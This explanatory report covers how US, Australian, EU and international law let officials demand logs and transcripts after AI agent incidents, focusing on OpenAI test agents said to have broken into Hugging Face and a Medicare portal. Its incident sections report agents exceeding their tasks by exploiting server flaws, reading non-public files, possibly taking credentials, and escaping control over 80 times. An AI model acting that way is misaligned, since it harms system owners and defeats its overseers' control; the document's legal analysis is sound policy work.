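A short incident notice can alert officials to an event, but they usually need a legal demand to see the underlying logs and transcripts. US law offers several kinds of demand, and officials generally have to prove more to obtain more private records. State and federal officials have made a series of demands on OpenAI since the attack on Hugging Face. The two states that have described the results both say they received less than they asked for.

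### Five ways to get a record

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 is the main federal law on records that companies hold for their customers. It covers companies that carry or store other people's communications, and it sets a different standard for demanding each kind of record.

| Tool | Who approves it | What it can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preservation demand | The investigating office | Nothing yet, but the company must keep what it has | Cannot restore deleted records |
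| Investigative subpoena | Usually the agency itself | The company's own documents, and basic details of a customer's account | The company can contest it in court |
| Court order under the Act | A judge, on specific facts | Other account records, without content | Needs a criminal investigation |
| Warrant | A judge, on probable cause | Content, such as prompts and answers | Needs evidence of a crime and a specific target |
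| Emergency disclosure | The company | Whatever the company believes the emergency requires | Voluntary |

Suppose a customer's AI agent is attacking a hospital's computers, and the police have traced it to an account at a laboratory. They would probably start with a preservation demand. If the Act covers the laboratory, the laboratory must keep the account's existing records for 90 days, and the police can renew the demand for another 90.

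With a subpoena, the police could get the customer's name, address, payment details, connection times and IP addresses. For other records that reveal no content, such as a list of the machines the account contacted, they would need a court order. To issue one, a judge would have to find reasonable grounds to believe that the records were relevant and material to a criminal investigation.

The police would normally need a warrant to get the prompts and answers, because these are content. The Act's text allows demands short of a warrant for some stored content. But in *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for email, and federal prosecutors and large providers generally follow that rule.

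The court order and the warrant both depend on a suspected crime, which could be a problem when an AI agent acts without instructions, because US computer-crime law mostly punishes people who intend to gain unauthorised access. In the first hours, the police can reasonably suspect a human attacker. If they then learn that nobody ordered the attack, their grounds for a warrant may weaken just as the laboratory's records become more important.

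In an emergency, the laboratory may disclose a customer's communications without waiting for any of these demands if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. An attack on a hospital would probably qualify, but an agent quietly copying a software company's files probably would not. A separate exception lets the laboratory disclose what it must to protect its own property.

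The Act permits emergency disclosure but doesn't require it, so the company has to judge how serious the danger is. Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development* cites a report that in 2025 OpenAI flagged the account of the alleged attacker in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, Canada, but did not report the threats to the police. OpenAI later agreed to new policies for working with Canadian police. British Columbia has sued the company for failing to report the activity, according to tv3.lt's *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme*.

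The Act also lets a laboratory give account records that reveal no content to a private company, but the laboratory needs an exception or a legal demand before giving them to the government. If the hospital were private, the laboratory could therefore tell the hospital whose account was being used to attack it, and the hospital could tell the police.

### Customer conversations and a developer's own tests

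The Stored Communications Act protects communications that customers entrust to a company. When a laboratory tests its own agent, there is no customer, so the Act generally gives the transcript of the test no special protection. An ordinary subpoena can compel the laboratory to produce it, along with emails and engineering reports.

Alabama could therefore use a civil subpoena, without a judge, to demand OpenAI's records of the Hugging Face attack. If a customer's agent had carried out the same attack, and if the Act covers conversations with AI models, the state could have used the subpoena to get little more than the customer's identity and connection times. It would have needed a criminal investigation and a warrant to get the prompts from OpenAI. Officials thus have easier legal access to records of internal tests than to customers' prompts, although outsiders are less likely to know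 that the tests took place.

How the Act applies to AI chats is unsettled, because Congress wrote it for services such as email and rented data processing. An email company carries messages between people, whereas an AI laboratory is arguably the recipient of the messages users send to its chatbot. The Act lets the recipient of a message consent to its disclosure, so a laboratory that counted as the recipient would have much more freedom to hand over chats.

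A user could reply that the laboratory stores and processes data on the user's behalf, which the Act also protects. But that protection applies only if the laboratory is not authorised to access the content for other purposes. A laboratory that trains models on its customers' chats might fail this condition, while one that promises a business never to do so might meet it, so two customers could have different legal protection for the same prompt.

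An agent's transcript is even harder to classify, because it may consist mostly of commands and the responses of outside machines. A court would have to decide whether these are the customer's communications or the laboratory's operating records.

The Constitution may protect chats even where the Act does not. The reasoning in *Warshak* seems to apply, since people confide in chatbots much as they do in email, but the Supreme Court has not decided the question. Cen and colleagues note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called for something like an "AI privilege". A privilege would go further than a warrant requirement, because it could keep a conversation out of court even when the police had good grounds to seek it.

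Prosecutors already use chatbot conversations as evidence. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that prosecutors reviewed the ChatGPT logs of the man accused of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Florida's attorney general later sued OpenAI.

### Telephone and internet records

The Stored Communications Act also covers telephone companies and internet providers. Police can usually obtain the name behind an IP address with a subpoena, but they generally need a court order for stored flow records.

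Retention rules are much stronger for telephone calls than for internet traffic. A long-standing Federal Communications Commission rule requires carriers to keep billing records of long-distance calls, including the numbers, date, time and length, for 18 months. No general US law requires internet providers to keep flow records or a history of who had which IP address. An investigator could therefore find a record of a year-old long-distance call but no record of an AI agent's connection to its target last month.

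Privacy rules also differ between telephone and broadband service. Section 222 of the Communications Act restricts how telephone carriers use and disclose details of customers' calls. An appeals court ruled in January 2025 that ordinary broadband service falls outside that part of the Act. The Stored Communications Act still limits what broadband providers can voluntarily disclose to the government.

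The European Union once required providers to keep traffic records for six months to two years. Its highest court struck down that law in 2014 as too broad an intrusion on privacy. Retention now varies by country, within limits the court has set in later cases.

To find out whether an agent is still active, officials need new records as well as stored ones. A US court can order a provider to record the addresses a customer's connections go to, but not the content of those connections, if a government lawyer certifies that the information is relevant to a criminal investigation. During a serious ongoing attack on a computer, designated senior prosecutors can authorise this recording at once and apply for the order within 48 hours. This may be the most useful power in US surveillance law for tracing an AI agent that is still active, though it too requires a suspected crime.

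### What officials demanded from OpenAI

On 3 August 2026, 13 days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face breach, 15 state attorneys general sent the company a joint letter. They told it to preserve every record of the breach, including any notes an agent had left for future versions of itself (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). They also wanted OpenAI to stop its advanced hacking tests until it could show that it was controlling them responsibly (Novaknown, 2026, *Alabama Put OpenAI’s Agent Escape Under Subpoena*).

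After receiving the letter, OpenAI could hardly claim that it didn't expect a lawsuit. The letter was also fairly well timed. Even if OpenAI had been deleting test transcripts after 30 days, those from the attack would still have existed on 3 August, although those behind the 27 June warning would already have been deleted.

Alabama, one of the 15 states, went further on 20 August, when its Attorney General's Office issued *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026). The office gave OpenAI until 14 September to answer 16 requests under the state's law against deceptive trade practices. It demanded all documents about the intrusion and the tests that led to it, and a list of every account, credential and computer system involved. It also asked about other unauthorised intrusions by OpenAI's models.

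Some requests covered more than the agents' actions. OpenAI had to identify every employee who had raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and produce the related documents. These records could help explain why staff let the tests continue after the early warnings. But compiling a list of internal critics could discourage employees from complaining in writing.

The subpoena required OpenAI to say who had destroyed any document it no longer had, when and why. Someone at the company had to swear that the search was complete and the documents were authentic, and list people who could testify to this. OpenAI also had to supply a hash of each file so that investigators could detect later changes.

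None of the subpoena's 16 requests mentions agents' transcripts or chains of thought by name, although "all documents" should include them. The technical instructions suit emails better than transcripts. By default, OpenAI had to deliver documents as images of letter-size pages, with no more than 1,000 images in a folder. At 500 words a page, a transcript of one million tokens would fill about 1,500 pages. If each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts that the outside investigators received were that long, together they would fill nearly two million pages. The subpoena lets companies produce databases in their original form, so the two sides could probably have agreed on a more practical format.

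Alabama did not get a complete answer by the deadline. On 16 September Katherine Robertson, the official leading the state's investigation, told CBS News that it "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). She said the state was in contact with OpenAI but did not say what it had received. Robertson was also the Republican candidate for attorney general, so she had a political interest in appearing tough on the company.

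California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) describes the subpoena as part of a broader inquiry into OpenAI's cybersecurity incidents and risks.

On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI. His complaint, quoted in CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026), alleges that the company answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications. If this is true, California had received far less than the outside researchers, who had read most of the relevant transcripts by mid-August under an agreement with OpenAI.

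The complaint also says OpenAI told the state it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) stresses that these are incidents the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about them, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). Without those answers, officials can't tell how many of these incidents resembled the Hugging Face attack and how many were trivial.

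OpenAI disputes that it was uncooperative. Its spokesperson told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and published detailed technical and independent reports (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. As a party to a lawsuit, California can now request evidence through pre-trial discovery, with a judge to settle disputes, but this could take months.

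The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, sent civil subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Each was more than 50 pages long, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The FTC asked for documents about the security incidents. It also asked for marketing materials and privacy policies, which let investigators in a deception case compare a company's promises with its conduct. Those materials would be of little use to an official trying to find out whether an agent is still running. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders may not learn what the companies hand over.

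The Senate also has an inquiry into the breach. A senator's letter to a company has no legal force, but a committee can issue a subpoena and the Senate can ask a federal court to enforce it. Congress doesn't have to suspect a violation, because it can investigate to decide whether new laws are needed.

### When monitoring becomes a government search

All these demands concern records a company already has. A government might also want cloud providers to monitor continuously for dangerous activity and report what they find. In the United States, this raises a problem under the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches by the government.

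The Fourth Amendment generally does not restrain private companies. A cloud provider that scans its own network for intruders and finds a runaway AI agent has not carried out a government search. But Lu argues that a court may treat a provider as the government's agent if the provider has no reason of its own to monitor its customers' data. The monitoring might then require a warrant, and a court could exclude results obtained without one from a criminal trial.

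A firewall like the one that caught Alibaba's mining agent would probably be legally safe, since providers run firewalls to protect their own business. A law requiring providers to search every customer's machines for dangerous models would be harder to defend, because few would do this unless required.

A search by a private company can count as a government search even if the government only encouraged it. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railway companies as government searches, including some that federal rules permitted but did not require. It upheld the tests without warrants because of the need for railway safety. A government could make a similar argument about AI, but constantly monitoring every cloud customer is much broader than testing a train crew after an accident.

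The outcome also depends on the kind of record. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose their constitutional expectation of privacy in information they give to a company, such as the telephone numbers they dial. Lu thinks this doctrine may allow the government to collect figures on computing use, but not content that a customer has encrypted so that the provider cannot read it.

Even usage figures may be protected if they reveal enough about a customer. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required a warrant for a week or more of mobile-phone location records, although the phone company had collected them for its own purposes. Long-term records of everything a customer's machines connected to might raise a similar concern.

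A provider could ask customers to consent to monitoring in its terms of service. Lu considers that consent valid only if the terms are specific and clear enough. An attacker using a stolen account wouldn't have read them, but would have a weak claim to privacy in somebody else's account.

Providers also have constitutional rights. Lu thinks the government can probably make them disclose routine facts, but requiring subjective judgements about customers may violate the First Amendment's protection against compelled speech. The Commerce Department's 2024 draft rule had this weakness because it did not explain who would assess whether a model's capabilities were dangerous, or how.

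A provider may also be entitled to challenge a demand before it hands over records. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand first. A system giving officials direct access to cloud customers' records would probably face the same objection unless it included such a review or an exception for emergencies.

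### The privatization of proof

A party with a legal way to demand a record can still fail to get it. Cen and colleagues call one cause the "privatization of proof", in which a private company controls the evidence and requesters must justify asking for it with information that the company also controls.

Most defendants could not obtain the source code of TrueAllele, a DNA-analysis program. In a 2015 California case, the court reasoned that the defence already understood the program's method from patents and published articles. But the same method can give different results depending on how programmers turn it into code, and articles don't show those choices.

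A New Jersey court reached the opposite result in 2021, partly because an audit of a different program's source code had found that it left out some weak DNA evidence. That choice could overstate the likelihood of guilt, and it was missing from the program's documentation. The auditors had the code only because a judge had ordered its release in an earlier case. The New Jersey defendant could therefore point to a concrete danger because someone else had already obtained evidence that most defendants couldn't get.

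The New Jersey court also noted that TrueAllele's developer had written six of the seven studies supporting its reliability. A government that accepts an AI laboratory's technical report instead of its logs is similarly relying on the developer's own account, even if the report is honest.

Cen and colleagues argue that one kind of access can sometimes make up for the lack of another. A laboratory that considers a model too dangerous to share might instead provide full transcripts, design documents and supervised tests.

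One proposal is a three-part test for judges. Under the first part, a request fails if the requester could prove its claim with what it already has, or if it could not prove the claim even with everything the company has.

In the second part, the judge weighs the requested access against a baseline, the minimum access needed to reproduce the basic elements of the legal claim. The request passes if:

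**requested benefit ÷ requested risk ≥ baseline benefit ÷ baseline risk**

The benefit is roughly what the requester would have to spend to get equivalent access some other way. The risk is the company's possible loss multiplied by its likelihood. Suppose the baseline is a limited set of test queries, worth $2 million to the state, with an expected loss of $1 million for the company. The baseline ratio of benefit to risk is then 2.

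The state wants all the transcripts of an incident, which are worth $9 million to it. The laboratory estimates a 10 percent chance of a leak that would cost it $30 million, an expected loss of $3 million. The ratio of value to expected loss is 3, so the request passes. If the state also wanted the model's weights, worth $100 million to it, at an expected loss of $200 million, the ratio would be 0.5 and that request would fail.

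In the third part, the laboratory can propose an alternative, such as letting officials read the transcripts on its premises. Here, that would cut the chance of a leak to 5 percent and the expected loss to $1.5 million, raising the ratio to 6. The judge could accept the alternative if officials could still establish the same facts and the ratio did not fall.

The test's weakness is that the company knows most about the risk and so supplies many of the numbers. In the example, if the laboratory claimed a 20 percent chance of a leak, the ratio for the transcripts would drop to 1.5 and the request would fail. Measuring benefit by replacement cost is also awkward, because an expensive model may provide little evidence. The first and third parts of the test correct some of these problems, but a judge would probably need independent technical advice to apply the second. Still, the test requires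 the company to explain a specific risk and offer a workable alternative, which is better than letting it refuse a request simply by claiming a trade secret.

### Where regulators are better placed

Government investigators can avoid part of the circular burden. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate merely to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law. The agency's demand must be within its authority, reasonably specific and relevant to the inquiry. Alabama did not have to prove that the attack had harmed anyone in the state, and Novaknown notes that no Alabama victim appears in the public evidence.

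A regulator can also begin with a broad request and narrow it later. Alabama defined the intrusion by citing OpenAI's and Hugging Face's published accounts, so it did not need to know which internal records existed. Many regulators can question employees under oath and demand written answers before filing a lawsuit. They can also often promise confidential treatment, which makes it harder for a company to refuse on grounds of secrecy.

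However, a company can object that a request as broad as "all documents" is excessive, or respond with so much material that nobody can find the important parts. Regulators also have many of the same shortages of expertise, computing power and software as private litigants. If a company refuses to comply with a subpoena, the agency has to go to court to enforce it, and a state pursuing a company based elsewhere may first have to show that its courts have jurisdiction over that company.

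The European Commission has more specialised powers under the AI Act, which it has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can demand the technical documentation the Act requires and any further information it needs to check compliance. It must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. Before the Commission makes a formal demand, its AI Office may hold a structured discussion with the developer.

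Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the information from Article 91 is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can appoint independent experts and require access to the model through an API or other technical means, including the source code. No state consumer-protection law gives officials such a clear right to test a model, and officials can learn things from testing that a transcript doesn't show.

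The penalties are also larger. A developer that refuses a request, gives misleading information or denies access to its model risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €600 million. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, as well as any profits OpenAI made from the alleged misconduct.

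But these powers exist to enforce the AI Act, not to manage every emergency. The Act has an exemption for research and testing, so OpenAI could dispute whether Article 92 covers the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The Commission would have a stronger case for examining GPT-5.6 Sol if OpenAI offered it in Europe. Neither article lets officials enter a laboratory and search for records. Their process of requests, deadlines and consultation suits an investigation better than the first hours of a crisis. The powers are also too new to judge how quickly developers will comply.

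### Secrecy, privilege and liability

Companies often have legitimate reasons to resist a demand, and each calls for a different safeguard.

Trade secrecy is the most familiar objection to handing over records. A transcript may reveal how a laboratory trains its models, and a leak could help competitors or attackers. But a court can issue a protective order limiting who may read the material, and federal law makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose trade secrets without authorisation. The AI Act also requires the Commission to protect them. Officials can read especially sensitive records on the laboratory's premises. With these protections available, trade secrecy can justify restricting access but seldom justifies refusing it. Alabama's subpoena allowed OpenAI to withhold or redact legally privileged material, but not material that was only commercially sensitive.

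Legal privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers, and related rules protect documents prepared for a lawsuit. Neither protects the underlying facts, and an agent's transcript doesn't become privileged just because a lawyer later reads it. An incident report is harder to classify because the company may have asked its lawyers to commission it. In a 2020 case over a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank to hand over an investigator's report because it would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

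The usual safeguard is a privilege log, which lists each withheld document and the reason for withholding it. Alabama required one that gave the author, recipients, date and subject. Laboratories could write a factual incident report separately from their legal advice, so that they can share the report without arguing about the advice. If a company voluntarily gives a regulator a privileged document, most federal courts will let private plaintiffs demand it too. A company would therefore have good reason to refuse to share one unless a statute or court order preserved the privilege.

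Classification can make it harder to request and preserve records. An intelligence agency may know which accounts a hostile group is using but be unable to tell the laboratory without exposing a source, so the laboratory doesn't know which records to preserve. Anthropic had a related problem in June, when officials ordered it to restrict its models without giving specific details of the security concern in writing. Governments can reduce this problem by giving a few laboratory staff security clearances in advance and preparing unclassified summaries that contain the account names or addresses to search for.

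The laboratory's own transcripts could also contain classified material if an agent broke into a government system. According to IBTimes UK, California says in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. Nothing suggests this data was classified. If it had been, outside investigators without clearances might have been unable to read the transcripts, and the laboratory would have needed a secure way to preserve them.

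Liability is the hardest obstacle to voluntary sharing. OpenAI told California about more than 80 incidents, and Bonta used the number against it when he announced the lawsuit. Other laboratories may decide to say as little as possible. But withholding information can also lead to a lawsuit. British Columbia is suing OpenAI for not sharing what it knew in the Tumbler Ridge case.

Some US laws partly protect companies that share information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies that share technical signs of a cyberattack, such as malicious addresses and code, in the approved way. It does not cover everything in an agent's transcript. Congress let the Act lapse in autumn 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so a company would have to check whether it was still in force.

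CIRCIA, the law behind the planned federal reporting rule, has a narrower but useful safeguard. It prevents a company's incident report from being demanded by the other side in a lawsuit or admitted as evidence, but the logs and other records the company already had remain available. A similar rule for AI incidents would let a laboratory warn the government quickly without giving plaintiffs a report to use against it in court. The rule should not protect a company that lies in its report or deletes the logs, because victims and prosecutors would still need those records to establish who was responsible.

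## When the records are in another country

American states can subpoena OpenAI and ask an American court to enforce the subpoena, but foreign governments usually can't, even when the company's agents have broken into their computers. Australia learned this in September 2026, when OpenAI told it that an agent had opened non-public files on a government website almost three months earlier.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

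Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, had a website where anyone could look up Medicare statistics. On 18 June 2026 (early on 19 June in Australia), OpenAI was testing an agent that had no customer and lacked the safeguards of its public models. The agent's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in parts of Victoria, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI’s AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful*. When the agent couldn't get the figures the normal way, it found a flaw that let it run commands on the Medicare server without a password. It read internal files and wrote a small test file to the server.

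Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had documented the incident by 12 August, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It told Services Australia 29 days later, on 10 September, by emailing an inbox where members of the public report security flaws. Staff opened the email about 36 hours after it arrived and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator heard about the incident nine days after the email.

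Australia held the server and its logs, which might have recorded the commands and the address they came from, but nobody had a reason to check them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wanted investigators to find out why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

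OpenAI's delay also made the Australian logs less useful. They were 55 days old on 12 August and 84 days old on 10 September, when OpenAI sent its warning. An agency that kept web logs for 60 days could have checked a warning sent on 12 August, but not the later one. How long Services Australia kept its logs is not public.

Only OpenAI could show what the agent's instructions were, which model it ran, why it persisted and where else it had been. OpenAI's email gave a short description of the flaw and offered a briefing and "supporting evidence as available". It is unclear from public accounts what evidence OpenAI then provided, or whether Australia received the transcript.

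The email may also have been wrong about credentials. It said OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed any, but two later accounts, Edison's *Australia Plans New Law to Hold AI Companies Liable* (2026) and Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*, list credentials among the things the agent obtained. If those accounts are right, an agency that trusted the email might have left its passwords unchanged.

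The email covered only the Medicare portal. OpenAI later described activity on two New South Wales services, one for crime maps and one for fire history, and on a Victorian health reporting system where agents had found an exposed access key. All three systems belong to state governments, which had to check them themselves.

### What changed after the October hearing

Kwon apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman had declined to appear (*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, The Straits Times, 2026). A parliament has little power over a witness who stays abroad.

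Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first, but would now notify victims even with partial information. It had already done so once, alerting New South Wales to another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Kwon credited the speed to new real-time monitoring of models in training. That is much faster than 84 days, but OpenAI was still following a standard it had set for itself.

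Meanwhile, OpenAI was searching about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, using around 7,000 AI chips, which cost more than $500,000 a day. It had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Few governments could run such a search themselves, even if they had a legal right to the data.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, without publishing the review's findings. The recommendations are less definite than the headlines suggest. The third, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review creates no new duty and sets no start date. Albanese also promised a new regulator that could impose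 significant penalties, with legislation to follow in 2027.

The inquiry's final report made 46 recommendations. According to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), the report calls for independent evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a laboratory's systems. Laboratories that train their models abroad could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. That would let Australia see the kind of records it lacked in September, but none of the recommendations has changed the law.

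### Four routes to records held abroad

A government that wants more than a company volunteers can turn to four main international arrangements. Governments built all of them for criminal investigations.

| Route | Who can use it | What it can obtain | Main conditions | Time | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual legal assistance | A central authority, usually a justice ministry, acting for police or prosecutors | Almost any evidence, including a company's own records | A criminal matter, and a US warrant for customers' content | Often 6 to 24 months | In force between Australia and the US since 1999 |
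| CLOUD Act agreement | Police and some other agencies, with an order under their own law | Customers' content, traffic records and account details | A serious crime and a specific target that is not American or in the US | No fixed deadline | In force for the UK since 2022 and Australia since 2024 |
| Budapest Convention contact network | Contact points in about 80 countries | Preservation of stored data, and some traffic records | A criminal investigation | Staffed day and night | Convention in force since 2004 |
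| EU e-Evidence Regulation | Judges and prosecutors in every EU country except Denmark | Customers' content, traffic records and account details | Criminal proceedings, usually for a serious offence if they want content | 10 days, or 8 hours in an emergency | Has applied since 18 August 2026 |

*Mutual legal assistance* means that one government asks another to collect evidence for it. Australian police would ask their Attorney-General's Department, which would write to the US Justice Department. An American prosecutor would then obtain whatever order or warrant US law required, collect the records from the company and send them back. In 2013 a review group appointed by President Obama put the average wait for records from the US at about ten months. At that speed, a request sent on 15 September 2026, the day Services Australia confirmed the flaw, would produce records in July 2027.

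The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, allows the American government to sign agreements that let a foreign order go straight to an American company, without a US prosecutor or judge reviewing it first. Under Australia's agreement, the order must concern an offence with a maximum sentence of at least three years. A judge or tribunal member in Australia approves the order, and an office in the Attorney-General's Department checks that it complies with the agreement. The US opened talks on similar agreements with the EU in 2019 and Canada in 2022.

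Australia and the US both belong to the Budapest Convention, a treaty on cybercrime. Each member runs a contact point that can ask another country to preserve data at once. That country must then keep the data for at least 60 days while the requesting country prepares a formal request. If the preserved records show that a connection passed through a provider in a third country, the country that preserved them must quickly disclose enough traffic data to identify that provider. This could help trace an agent that works through relays. A second protocol would add faster procedures for emergencies, but it needs five ratifications to take effect and had not reached that number in 2025.

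The EU's regulation allows a judge in one member country to send an order directly to a provider's office or legal representative in another. A related directive makes foreign companies that serve EU customers name somebody to receive these orders. An Australian court cannot use the regulation. The eight-hour deadline applies when there is an imminent threat to somebody's life or safety, including from an attack on critical infrastructure.

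### An attack that is still under way

Suppose an agent is attacking a hospital in Melbourne, and its commands come from a customer's account at an American laboratory. The police suspect a human attacker, so they have a serious crime to investigate. They could use the contact network that morning to have the account's records preserved.

Reading those records would take longer. The CLOUD Act agreement covers the prompts only if the account's user is neither American nor in the United States, and the police may not yet know who the user is. If the user turns out to be in Texas, the police would have to request the prompts through mutual legal assistance instead.

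The laboratory might want to help at once, but the emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act lets a company give a customer's messages to an American government body, not to a foreign one. The Australian police could ask the FBI to obtain the prompts and pass on what it learned. The Act does leave the company free to give a foreign government the customer's name, payment details and connection records, so officials who need an answer within the hour should probably start by asking for those.

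If the hospital were in Lyon, a French judge could order the laboratory to produce the prompts within eight hours, though American law might still forbid the laboratory to comply. The EU's rules also may not cover a chatbot, because they apply to services that process data for users only if storing the data is a defining part of the service.

All four routes deal with evidence, and none requires the laboratory to stop the agent. The hospital would do better to call the laboratory and ask it to close the account.

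### When there is no crime and the agent belongs to the company

These arrangements fit the Medicare case much less well than the hospital attack. The first problem is that they require a crime. Australian Federal Police told the inquiry that they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story compiled from other outlets' reports. A formal report might not have helped for long, because computer-crime laws generally require intent and OpenAI says nobody intended the break-in. OpenAI's explanation therefore weakens the basis for a criminal request for the records needed to check that explanation.

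Even with a criminal investigation, Australia's CLOUD Act agreement would probably have been useless, for three separate reasons:

- The basic Australian offence of unauthorised access to restricted data carries a maximum of two years, a year below the agreement's threshold.
- Australia may not use the agreement to target a company incorporated in the US, and OpenAI is one.
- The agreement covers data that a company handles for its users, and this test had no user.

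The EU's regulation would have had a similar weakness if the agent had entered a French portal instead. It covers data about services offered in the EU, and an unreleased model in an internal test is probably not such a service. Governments can use mutual legal assistance to get a company's own documents, but only in a criminal matter, and American officials might hesitate to force disclosure over conduct that is not a crime under US law.

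One of the recommendations that Australia accepted could change this. Under it, officials are to consider a "failure to prevent" offence for developers that do not take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm. Ministers presented the offence as a way to punish companies, but it would also give police something to investigate and a suspect to name when an agent acts without instructions. Police could then request the transcript through mutual legal assistance, though this would still take months. They still could not use a direct order, because the agreement protects American companies.

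Some routes lie outside criminal law. A US statute lets federal courts order a person or company in their district to produce documents for use in a foreign proceeding, including a civil one. In *Intel v. Advanced Micro Devices* (2004), the Supreme Court held that the proceeding need not have begun, as long as it is within reasonable contemplation. An Australian regulator preparing a court case could try this. A parliamentary inquiry or a government review probably could not use the statute, because neither is a tribunal deciding a case. The US Federal Trade Commission can also use its investigative powers on behalf of foreign consumer-protection agencies, but only for matters such as deceptive business practices.

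OpenAI could have avoided all of this by voluntarily sending the transcript to the Australian government in August, since the Stored Communications Act generally doesn't restrict sharing records of a company's own tests. Fear of liability may discourage companies from doing this, and Australia is considering protections for those that report promptly. Under the inquiry's version, regulators couldn't base penalties on information a company was required to disclose, but they could still investigate independently.

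### Which country's law applies

A company can have its headquarters in one country and store its records in a second, while the harm occurs in a third. Suppose an American laboratory's agent attacks a bank in Sydney. The laboratory keeps the agent's transcripts in a data centre in Ireland, but the staff who can open them are in California.

US law settled part of this problem after a dispute over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. A 2013 US warrant demanded the emails, but in 2016 an appeals court held that the warrant did not reach data abroad. Congress reversed that result in the CLOUD Act, which requires a company under US jurisdiction to produce data it controls, wherever the data is stored. An official should therefore ask who can retrieve a record before asking where it is.

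Other countries' laws can still prevent a company from handing over records. European data-protection law does not recognise a foreign court's demand for personal data unless an international agreement supports it, although the company may have another lawful ground for the transfer. China's Data Security Law forbids organisations to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. If the agent in Sydney had used a model hosted in Shanghai, Australia would need the Chinese government's approval as well as the company's cooperation.

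American law creates conflicts too. If an Australian court ordered a laboratory to hand over a customer's prompts outside the CLOUD Act agreement, the Stored Communications Act might forbid the laboratory to obey, and it would have to break one country's law or the other's. Under the e-Evidence Regulation, a company facing this kind of conflict has ten days to explain it, and a court in the country that issued the order then weighs both countries' interests. The procedure protects companies from conflicting demands, but it also gives an unwilling company a way to delay.

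### Local copies and local duties

A government could try to avoid these problems with *data localisation*, a rule that companies must store certain data inside the country. India's central bank has required this for payment records since 2018, so that it can supervise payment companies without asking a foreign government for help. If an AI company had to keep a local copy of customers' chats and account records, those records would be within reach of local courts. An official investigating a customer in Melbourne could then serve an order in Melbourne, if staff there could open the files.

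Localisation has considerable drawbacks. Each country's copy needs its own storage, staff and protection, and increases the risk of theft and surveillance. Strict rules can make it harder for a company's security team to compare attacks across borders, which matters for agents that move between countries in minutes. Small countries may lose services if companies decide that a local data centre isn't worth building. Localisation also doesn't give a country exclusive control, because an American company would still have to produce data it stores in Australia in response to a valid American warrant.

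A rule requiring local copies of Australian customers' data would also not have helped in the Medicare case, because the agent had no Australian customer. OpenAI created the agent's instructions, transcript and training history for its own research, so even if a copy of every Australian's ChatGPT conversations had been stored in Sydney, it could have contained nothing about the break-in.

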